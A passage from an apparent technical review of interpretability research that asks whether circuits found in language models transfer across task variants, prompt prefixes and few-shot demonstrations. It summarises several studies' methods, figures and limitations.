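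Nainani and colleagues also extracted new circuits for the two variants. Both contained every component of the original circuit and shared most of its connections (92% and 85%), and the added connections came from the extra tokens. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The reused components support this conclusion for two mild variants in one small model. The original circuit's high scores on those variants don't support it, because the ablation guaranteed that the circuit would discard the right name.

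### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H") and ends with an incomplete sentence about one of the boxes ("Box E contains the"). They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of words. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to extract a circuit containing the top 5% of the model's connections and kept another 200 prompts for testing.

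They then compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect. For variants $i$ and $j$, the question was how far the circuit from $i$ fell short of the circuit from $j$ on prompts from $j$:

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit extracted from variant $i$, $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$, and $f$ is faithfulness, with the fully ablated model as the baseline.

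Some shortfall could arise by chance, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples from its 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored the same circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores. The median floor was 0.056. A transfer counted as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

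The models were not accurate enough on some tasks to make the test meaningful, which left 136 pairs:

| Task | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Four of the seven complete failures involved indirect object identification. Three of those four came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in both directions in every model. The remaining three complete failures were in entity binding, between questions about the last box in a list of eight and questions about an earlier one.

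The position of a box in the list could greatly affect a circuit's score, even when transfer failed in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit extracted from questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit extracted from questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on them. On first-box questions, the eighth-box circuit did at least as well as the first-box circuit. (The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on these questions as 0.93, but the full results table gives 0.80.) Of all the connections in either circuit, 41% appeared in both, compared with 60% to 76% for circuits from neighbouring positions.

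Rai and colleagues' example prompts for the first three positions share the same list of eight boxes and differ only in the closing question. If the list is the prefix, its cached keys and values are the same in all three prompts. A fixed prefix therefore doesn't guarantee that one circuit will explain the answers to every query that follows it.

The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may partly overlap. Their tables also support another possible explanation, that some circuits perform poorly on every variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight items. It still counts as failing to transfer to the longer lists because the circuits extracted from those lists scored far higher.

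The rule also penalises a circuit only for scoring below the full model, so a circuit that scores above it passes. Nainani and colleagues show that scoring above the full model can be a sign of an unfaithful circuit. The noise floor reflects chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the extraction, where a fresh sample of the same variant might have produced a better or worse circuit.

Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms than failure in one, because a generally weak circuit can't explain it. Rai and colleagues make their strongest claim only about the seven pairs that failed both ways. The circuits in these pairs shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits extracted from two halves of the same variant. But not all of the fourteen shortfalls were large. One was 0.059 against a floor of 0.053, and another was 0.064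 against a floor of 0.047.

### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues show why a high faithfulness score can mislead when researchers include several versions of a task, or several prefixes, in the dataset as a safeguard. They first confirmed that circuits for different tasks do not substitute for one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where it did worse than the fully ablated model. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

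They then extracted a single circuit from a dataset containing equal numbers of prompts from the two tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the specialised circuit for each task. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness scores gave no sign that the software had combined two mechanisms.

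Suppose half the prompts in a capital-city dataset begin with demonstrations and the other half with a written instruction. One circuit might be faithful to the model on both halves even if the model used a different mechanism after each prefix.

Mixing had this effect on all ten task pairs in the main experiments, which estimated each connection's importance with a method called EAP-IG. With EAP, a rougher approximation that takes less computation, it had the effect on only seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit worked mainly for one task, scoring 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

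Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging. They cluster prompts by which connections matter for each one, then extract a circuit from each cluster. In the seven pairs with no transfer either way, the clusters mostly matched the variants. All the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell in clusters dominated by one variant. Four of the seven pairs also yielded circuits that clearly covered different variants. But for pairs with transfer in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The method can suggest where to look for a prefix effect, but it would probably miss a subtle one.

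### Tracing one prompt at a time

Another way to avoid averaging is to trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by looking for what made each attention head attend where it did. Their method needs only one run of the model. It doesn't need a second prompt to patch from or the substitute networks that attribution graphs require.

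It starts from a head's attention score before the softmax. The matrix that combines the head's query and key matrices can be split into pairs of directions, which turns the score into a sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k (x_d\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ is the residual stream at the attending position, $x_s$ is the residual stream at the position it attends to, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are a pair of directions, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that pair. Each pair contributes to the score only if earlier components have written something along $u_k$ at one position and along $v_k$ at the other.

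In this method, a signal is one earlier component's contribution along one of these directions. The software ranks the signals by their effect on the head's attention to a given token and removes them, starting with the largest effect, until that attention drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the connections in the circuit. The software then repeats the process for the attention heads that sent them, working back through the model.

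Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect-object prompts with 15 surface wordings, such as sentences opening with "While" or "Then", and two name orders. In recipient-first prompts, the recipient's name comes before the giver's ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"). Giver-first prompts swap those two names ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave").

When the circuits were grouped by how many signals they shared, those in GPT-2 small split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, and the surface wording made no clear difference. The Pythia-160M circuits formed more clusters, which were smaller and followed the wording. The two small models were therefore sensitive to different features of the prompt on the same task, so a list of harmless changes drawn up for one model may not apply to another.

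The two GPT-2 clusters used many of the same heads. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, appeared in both but received markedly different signals. In the giver-first prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the team's software described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8, the S-inhibition head that behaved differently in the tests by Nainani and colleagues, writes a matching feature at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two features match. In a recipient-first prompt, the answer is the first name in the pair, so this cue doesn't help, and the name mover depends on more general features, such as one for tokens that complete a sequence.

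The name mover copies the correct name in both cases, but the model identifies that name in different ways. Comparing only the heads would not have revealed this difference.

The verbal descriptions are less well supported than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and they passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing the test shows only that a description fits a signal's strongest examples better than it fits random examples, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. The method also does not trace what caused a feed-forward network to send a signal, so it can miss part of the mechanism.

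A multilingual version of the task gave a similar result. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared components, but they clustered first by sentence template and then by language within each template. Circuits were more alike for more closely related languages. Circuit distance had correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 with two measures of linguistic distance, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

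### Different circuits that perform alike

Makou and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They kept the prompt's structure constant and changed only how common its words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. Four conditions each drew their words from a single frequency band, based on how often the words occurred in the models' training data, and a fifth mixed the bands.

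The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The software tested connections one at a time and removed each one whose removal barely changed the output. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model, so the words in the prompts influenced which connections the software kept.

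Makou and colleagues then tested whether those differences mattered. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the other conditions. Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover practically all of the full circuits' accuracy.

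In another test, which did not depend on the extracted circuits, the team replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The home band kept a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029. This disappeared when the team replaced disabled activations with zeros, but that harsher method also reduced the larger models' accuracy to nearly zero, which left little room for an advantage to show. When the team used averages instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, though in the largest model the benefit elsewhere fell to 66% of the benefit at home. There could be a slight specialisation that these tests are not sensitive enough to confirm.

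In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the software had kept more connections for rare words, so it may not show that rare words need extra machinery. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, the circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

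The experiment with two cue tokens suggests that the method can detect different mechanisms, because the same procedure distinguished the two rules. But rules that rely on separate groups of components are easier to distinguish than two sets of signals arriving at the same head.

### Edges, heads, signals and performance

Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both tested the name-order prompts in GPT-2 small, so their results can be compared directly. Franco and colleagues found different signals for the two orders. Rai and colleagues found that the giver-first circuit scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit extracted from those prompts. When they measured the effect of removing each connection instead of estimating it, the giver-first circuit scored slightly higher than the recipient-first circuit, 0.93 to 0.87.

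Both results can be right. A connection in an ordinary circuit shows that one component's output affects another, but not what the output contains, so the same connections can support both name orders while carrying different information in each. Good performance after transfer shows that the circuit includes enough of the right pathways, but not that the model uses them in the same way. Makou and colleagues make this point themselves, citing Franco and colleagues as evidence that shared components do not guarantee identical computation.

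In the other direction, the recipient-first circuit failed on giver-first prompts. Measured directly, it scored 0.87 on recipient-first prompts but 0.54 on giver-first prompts, where the giver-first circuit scored 0.94. This fits the idea that giver-first prompts involve something extra, such as the "second item" signal, but neither team tested whether that signal explains the failure.

Makou and colleagues chose prompts for a task that seems to have only one mechanism, so that any difference between circuits would have to come from something other than the mechanism. When they moved the target word to before the first five words, which requires a different copying rule, Pythia-160M never got the answer right. Their results show that two circuits can look different for no functional reason, but not that the mechanism stays the same when sentence structure, list position or instructions change.

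Rai and colleagues relied mainly on performance after transfer, the kind of test that Makou and colleagues recommend, and not on overlap between circuits. Overlap turned out to be a poor guide, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Their study lacks several extractions of each circuit, which would show how much of a shortfall comes from the extraction.

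Overlap in components can also be misleading when a component recurs because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components (attention heads and whole feed-forward networks). They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

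These circuits were consistent within a task. With EAP-IG scores, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were barely specific to their task. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different scoring method. Much of the overlap between tasks came from feed-forward networks, which made up as much as 41% of a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B but only about 4% of the model's components.

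The pattern reversed for individual neurons. Disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage than disabling another task's, but a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. A study of prefixes could therefore find a stable or unstable mechanism depending on the size of the parts it counts. The scoring method can also matter more than the task. Circuits for the same task found with the two methods overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

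Li and Subramani found little specificity, while Rai and colleagues found that an addition circuit was useless for entity binding. These findings can both hold because the two groups ran opposite tests. Rai and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuit, so a circuit fails if it lacks anything the second task needs. Li and Subramani disabled the circuit itself, which harms the second task if the two tasks share any important component. Two tasks that depend on the same feed-forward networks but on different attention heads would produce both results.

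Makou and colleagues report that Sun (2025) found that how stable a model's circuit is across inputs predicts how well the model generalises. This gives researchers a reason to measure stability besides checking their methods. But Sun did not test whether an unstable circuit reflects a change in what the model computes. Some of the instability comes from the tools, since other research from 2025 found that the gradient-based scores used to find many circuits vary widely between inputs.

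### How little of this isolates the prefix

None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of a prefix, and most of their comparisons change the rest of the prompt too. For example, replacing "Mary and John" with "Person X and Person Y" changes the final clause as well as the text before it.

A few variants come closer to changing only the prefix. If the last clause ("John gave a drink to") counts as the query, swapping the two names in the opening clause changes only the text before the query and keeps the length the same. Adding a sentence about Mary also leaves the last clause intact. Rai and colleagues tested a variant like this, with "Mary was talking on the phone" before the last clause. The circuit from ordinary two-person prompts did as well on it as the variant's own circuit in GPT-2 small (0.61 against 0.56) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.85 against 0.84), but not in Llama-3.1-8B (0.83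 against 0.98). Makou and colleagues, working with Pythia-160M, removed the ten filler words from their copying prompts. The circuits with and without filler shared 54% of their combined connections, but transferred about as well as circuits from different frequency bands did.

In all these cases, though, the earlier text supplies the facts that the answer depends on, rather than specifying the task as demonstrations or an instruction would. A circuit that still works when a sentence about Mary is added might not work when a written instruction replaces three worked examples.

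In an appendix, Makou and colleagues ran one experiment with demonstrations that changed only the prefix. They presented the same short copying problem alone, after two worked examples of copying, and after those examples with their words scrambled. In Pythia-410m, with words from the rarest of the four main bands, accuracy was 68.0% with no prefix, 90.7% with the demonstrations and 46.2% with the scrambled version.

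In a trial run with few-shot prompts, extracting one circuit from Pythia-160M took 72.6 minutes, about twice as long as usual, and a standard extraction from Pythia-1.4b already took 13.9 hours. They measured only accuracy and extracted no circuits, so their data cannot show whether the demonstrations made the same copying circuit more reliable or brought other components into use.

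## Few-shot learning circuits tested on other demonstrations

Demonstrations specify the task, so replacing them tests whether the model still infers the task in the same way, which adding a sentence about Mary does not test. In an early study of this, *When Parts are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) measured what each attention head and feed-forward network adds directly to the scores of the possible labels, and counted how often that contribution alone would have picked the right label. This gives each component its own accuracy, which can be compared across prompts.

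In Llama-2-7B with four demonstrations, component accuracies depended more on the prompt's template than on the choice of demonstrations. Their average correlation was 0.79 between two sets of demonstrations in the same template, but only 0.34 between two templates with the same demonstrations. For pairs of templates with minimal differences, such as a space, a line break or the label words, the correlation was 0.57. In one such pair, the full model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic was 39% with one template and 89% with the other, yet the component accuracies had a correlation of 0.81.

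Component accuracy measures only what a component writes directly to the output. It misses the earlier components that supply that component with information, even though a circuit is meant to include them.

### Induction heads and a three-step circuit

Induction heads were the first candidate for a few-shot learning circuit. Olsson and colleagues describe them as working with heads in an earlier layer, which copy information about each token to the position after it. This is enough for literal repetition, but a few-shot prompt for labelling sentences rarely contains the query sentence twice, so the circuit has to match sentences by meaning.

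In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed a three-step circuit. The model first encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Other heads then copy this encoding into the label token. At the end of the prompt, induction heads attend to label tokens whose encodings resemble the query's and copy those labels. Some heads attended to the correct labels in all six datasets, while others did so in only one.

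They tested the steps by cutting connections in Llama 3 8B, which averaged 68.6% accuracy with four demonstrations. Cutting every connection from the labels to the end of the prompt lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. Removing the demonstrations altogether lowered it by 17.9 points, so the demonstrations must also help in ways that do not involve the third step. Cutting the second step cost only 3.4 points. Cho and colleagues suggest three bypass routes:

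- Several copies of the three-step circuit may run in parallel, spread over different heads and layers.
- The encoding of the query sentence may reach the output directly, with no lookup. Demonstrations would still help here, because they improve the encoding.
- A four-shot prompt contains a three-shot prompt, which contains a two-shot prompt. By the time the model reaches the query, it has already predicted a label for each earlier sentence, and later positions may copy those predictions. Cutting the connections this route needs cost 1.6 points.

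The ablations show that the connections matter, but the evidence for what information they carry is weaker because much of it came from probes and measures of similarity between activations.

### A lookup table inside the prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a similar lookup by intervening at each step. Their prompts have up to twelve demonstrations, each a short sentence followed by an arrow and an invented label. Pleasant sentences might have the label "foo" and complaints "bar". Since neither word means anything, the model can learn the mapping only from the prompt. They studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

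In Qwen3-4B, the steps are as follows:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or complaint) into the label token after it. The label token then holds both the class and the identity of the label.
2. At the arrow after the query sentence, two heads write the class of that sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from this arrow to the label tokens whose class matches, and copy those labels. Heads in later layers and feed-forward networks turn most of what they collect into the final scores.
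4. A gate allows this only if some label has appeared more than once.
5. About two dozen heads, called brakes, lower the score of the most recent label.

In effect, the demonstrations write a small table into the key-value cache, and the query determines which entries the readers use.

The evidence comes from twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one span. Patching an activation from one twin into the other shows how much of the difference in output that activation accounts for. Gao and Gao measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. A prefix-only change alters a demonstration but not the query.

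One kind of twin prompt swaps the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout and leaves the sentences unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, this swap changed the margin by −7.18, which reversed the answer. Copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of that change. For the eight reader heads with the most selective attention, copying the values changed the margin by −2.16, while copying the keys increased it slightly.

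Another kind of change to the demonstrations keeps the labels and replaces one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, so that "foo" now follows a complaint. This moved the margin by −2.87 on six-shot prompts, and the roles of keys and values switched. Copying the same eight readers' keys moved the margin by −0.55, while copying their values moved it by +0.10. When the replacement sentence had the same class as the original, the margin changed by only 0.08. So the values carry the label's identity, the keys carry the class of the labeled sentence, and other details of the sentence hardly affect the answer.

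To confirm that the readers matter, Gao and Gao selected twenty on one set of prompts and disabled them on a fresh set. This lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. But disabling any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09. No head contributes more than 0.2 directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 must come from at least seven heads.

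### A gate that depends on repeated labels

Qwen3-4B chose the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The model could still use a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated, which suggested a switch that depends on the whole prompt.

To isolate it, the researchers used pairs of four-shot prompts. In one prompt, two labels each appear twice, while the other replaces the last two labels with new ones so that no label repeats. The residual streams at the final arrow differed along one direction, which separated held-out pairs perfectly. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect a repeated label, and heads in layers 20 to 23 gather this information at the arrow.

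The gate works through the attention sink, an early position (here the prompt's first token) that absorbs attention a head does not use elsewhere. When no label repeated, one of the most selective readers (head 11 in layer 29) put 0.91 of its attention on the sink, leaving almost nothing for the labels. Adding the gate direction to such a prompt lowered the sink's attention score relative to that of a matching label by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2.

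Disabling the sixteen detecting heads removed only about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao do not know what produces the rest. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer clearly passes through the readers they identified.

They found a likely reason for the gate by training a small transformer from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. When the demonstrations always predicted the right answer, no gate developed. In another version, prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, so copying from them never helped. In four of five training runs, the model learned this version, and it developed a gate in all four.

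### Keeping only the named heads

Testing the circuit's faithfulness requires choosing a replacement for the disabled heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set. The test became informative only when the averages came from few-shot prompts with the same pair of labels. Their first version mistakenly mixed label pairs, which shifted some results by up to one unit of margin. The baseline for an ablation can therefore be as specific to a prefix as the circuit is.

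With matched averages, 79 named heads kept about 60% of the margin. Adding 110 heads, which the team found later using labels with real meanings, raised the circuit's margin above the full model's. Nainani and colleagues' study treated such a result as a bad sign, but Gao and Gao attribute theirs to the heads left out, which on balance lower the margin. They also replaced outputs only at the final arrow, so the test shows that these heads are enough to use the table of labels, assuming the table is already there.

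### A formula for one reader's attention

How much attention a reader pays to the matching labels depends on how many of them there are. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the query's class. Set the attention score of a non-matching label to zero, so that its weight is 1. Let $L$ be the score of a matching label, $S$ the score of the sink, and $r$ the combined weight of all other tokens. The share of attention on the matching labels is then

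$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}}$$

This is the softmax with its terms grouped by type, as the earlier split grouped them into prefix and content. The formula must hold if all labels of one type have the same score, but experiments can test whether a head keeps the same constants when the prompt changes. Since $r$ and $e^{S}$ appear only as a sum, measurements can determine only two constants per head, $e^{L}$ and $r+e^{S}$.

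For illustration, let $e^{L}=3$ and $r+e^{S}=76$. With six matching labels out of twelve,

$$m=\frac{6\times3}{18+6+76}=\frac{18}{100}=0.18$$

With nine out of eighteen, the proportion of matching labels is the same, but the labels as a group now outweigh more of the other tokens:

$$m=\frac{9\times3}{27+9+76}=\frac{27}{112}\approx0.24$$

With only two labels, one of which matches, the share falls to 3/80, or about 0.04.

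Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations divided among two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. They then used the same constants to predict attention in prompts with one label per class, which they had not used for fitting. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

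That result is reasonable for the most selective readers, which put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on matching labels when there were two classes. It is less impressive for the many heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention on those labels. On Gao and Gao's account, the gate should also be closed in these prompts because no label repeats. The sink's weight should then be larger than the fitted constants imply, which may explain some of the error.

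The formula did not accurately predict attention in longer prompts. Before testing prompts with eighteen demonstrations, Gao and Gao set a target of a median error below 0.07. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula predicted too much attention for 92% to 94% of heads.

Each head in the models divides a nearly fixed share of its attention among the matching labels, whereas in the formula extra matching labels draw attention away from everything else. The heads that read labels most selectively in Qwen put 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the sink at both prompt lengths, however many labels matched, and those in Llama put 0.42 to 0.45 there. Head 11 in layer 29 put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, while the formula's illustrative constants would give 0.24 for nine. Each matching label therefore received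 about 0.030 when there were six and 0.021 when there were nine.

Within twelve-shot prompts, attention to matching labels grows with the number of those labels, then levels off. The fitted constants reflected this levelling off, so they described twelve-shot prompts well without capturing what limits the head. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why the budgets stay fixed. The head did the same job at both prompt lengths, and only the fitted constants failed to carry over.

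### Other orders, labels and models

Reordering the twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin, but it shifted the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts. Readers favour labels near the end of the prompt, and the brakes offset this. Disabling 24 brakes nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39, and the model then tended to prefer whichever label came last. Averaging over many orders would hide both effects, and testing a single order could overstate or understate either one.

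Changing the label words had a greater effect on the circuit. With labels such as "animal" and "food", a model can answer partly from what the words mean. To separate the influence of the words' meanings from that of the demonstrations, Gao and Gao ran each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the sentences and the query the same. Half the sum of the two margins measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of the words' meanings. The two influences were about equally large in all three models.

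With real words as labels, keeping only the heads identified using invented labels preserved about a quarter of the part that follows the demonstrations in Qwen, and a little under half in SmolLM3 and Llama. In Qwen, the rest came mainly from the 110 heads mentioned earlier, and including them made the circuit's result statistically indistinguishable from the full model's. Many of these heads attend to matching labels in the same way when the labels are invented, but then barely affect the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that more heads can raise the score of a real word like "animal" than that of an arbitrary token. Changing the label words therefore left the lookup in place but changed which heads mattered for it.

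The three model families shared the main steps but differed in how they carried them out:

- The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still produced a label for 67% of prompts in which no label repeated, compared with 10% in Qwen.
- Qwen relies heavily on two heads to represent the query's class. SmolLM3 and Llama spread this job over many heads.
- Disabling the heads that detect repeated labels changed the gate signal as expected in all three models, but it changed the answers as expected only in Qwen.
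- In Llama, heads that a standard test identifies as induction heads kept the middle-layer readers on the sink. Disabling them raised the margin by about 1.

The last difference is a reason to be careful about applying one model's head labels to another, because heads selected with the same test score had nearly opposite effects in the two models.

All four Qwen3 sizes tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had readers, brakes and a working gate. The five strongest readers were at the same positions in the 4B and 8B models, which both have 36 layers, and so were the five strongest brakes. Gao and Gao cannot say whether this comes from how training began, the order of the training data or the task.

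The heads also worked in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. With real-word labels, the 189 heads from the base model preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while a random set preserved none. This part and the part that follows the words' meanings were both about two and a half times as large as in the base model. The test covered only one instruction-tuned model, and the prompts were still plain lists of labelled sentences, so it does not establish that the circuit operates in an ordinary conversation.

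### From one demonstration to ten

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, varied the number of demonstrations in a task where each demonstration is a sequence of three arbitrary tokens. The third token repeats the first under one rule (ABA) and the second under the other (ABB), and the model has to complete a new sequence. Yang, Campbell and colleagues described a three-stage circuit for this task in 2025. Abstraction heads represent tokens by their role, A or B, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the token with that role in the query.

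That earlier work focused on a large model that got more than 95% right after two demonstrations. Smaller models need more demonstrations, so researchers can examine the circuit before the model can do the task reliably. Gemma 2-2B scored 17% on ABA with one demonstration, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

Mostly the same heads ranked highest regardless of the number of demonstrations, but the size of their effects changed. In Gemma, four of the top five induction heads stayed in the top five at one, two, four and ten demonstrations, as did three of the top five heads in each of the other stages. On ABB, the measured effect of the strongest induction head grew about eightfold between one demonstration and ten. The rankings in Llama 3.1-8B were similarly stable.

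The top heads were less consistent in Qwen3-4B. Only one induction head and one abstraction head stayed in the top five throughout, although the top ten overlapped more. The effect of the leading induction head rose from 2.20 with one demonstration to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten as other heads gained influence. Wessel scored heads only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the one-shot circuit in Gemma describes the minority of ABA prompts on which the model succeeded and might look different on its failures.

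Patching gave evidence that does not depend on this selection. Wessel copied the outputs of the heads in all three stages from a ten-shot prompt into a one-shot prompt with the same rule and query, and Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Copying the induction and retrieval heads' outputs into a prompt with no demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. When the outputs came from an ABB prompt instead, Gemma gave the ABB answer to the same query. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18% accuracy, so most of the gain did not come from inserting the right token.

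Transfer was less complete when the ten-shot prompt followed the same rule but used entirely different tokens. For this test, Wessel patched only the induction heads into one-shot ABA prompts:

| Model | No patch | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 17% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 83% | 56% |

In Llama, the induction heads' output seems to represent the rule independently of the examples. In the other two models, its usefulness depends partly on the particular tokens in the prompt.

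Wessel concludes that demonstrations strengthen an existing circuit rather than assemble a new one. This partly fits the sentence-labelling results, since Gao and Gao could also improve answers by adding an internal signal that the prompt had not produced. But their gate depends on whether a label repeats, while Wessel's task has no fixed set of labels, and none of the three stages switched on suddenly. More demonstrations may therefore improve accuracy in different ways for different tasks.

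Some heads do appear in both studies. In Qwen3-4B, three of Wessel's top five retrieval heads after one demonstration were also among the five strongest readers in Gao and Gao's comparison of model sizes. The model has 1,152 heads, so this overlap is unlikely to be chance. These late heads may copy information in general, with earlier parts of the model directing them in different ways. Wessel found something similar in a second test in Gemma, which used letter sequences such as "a b c". The leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but the leading abstraction heads were different.

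### Demonstrations that affect one another

If few-shot learning works like a lookup table, each demonstration adds its own separate entry. Bakalova and colleagues tested how well Gemma-2 2B performs when demonstrations are processed separately. They let information pass from each demonstration's input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the end of the prompt, but blocked any exchange between demonstrations. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but fell below 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals.

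Restoring some connections between demonstrations, mostly between neighbours, brought every task to at least 90% of normal accuracy at ten shots. The circuits chosen on this model also reached 90% in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2. For country-capital pairs, the connections between answers mainly carried information about the kind of answer to expect. Replacing the activations from earlier capitals with those from other capitals did little harm to accuracy, while using those from random words lowered it.

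Interaction between demonstrations mattered even more when the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a task that turns present-tense verbs into the past tense, "put → put" is also consistent with copying the word. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was right 95% of the time. When the demonstrations could not affect one another, accuracy was 56%, down from 93% on ordinary prompts.

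Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the activations of the three unambiguous examples with activations from prompts in which all ten examples were unambiguous. Accuracy dropped sharply, which should not have happened if each example stored its information independently. What the model stores at an unambiguous example therefore depends on whether the examples around it are also unambiguous, so a finding about what is stored at one demonstration can depend on the demonstrations before it.

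In a follow-up from the same group, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how demonstrations combine in the function vector, the combined output of a few heads that encodes the task at the end of the prompt. They found that a weighted sum of vectors from the individual demonstrations approximates the function vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The demonstrations affect one another mainly by changing the weights in this sum. In ordinary ten-shot prompts, their interaction moves some attention from later examples to earlier ones. In ambiguous prompts, it concentrates attention on the examples that identify the task.

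### The same roles in different heads

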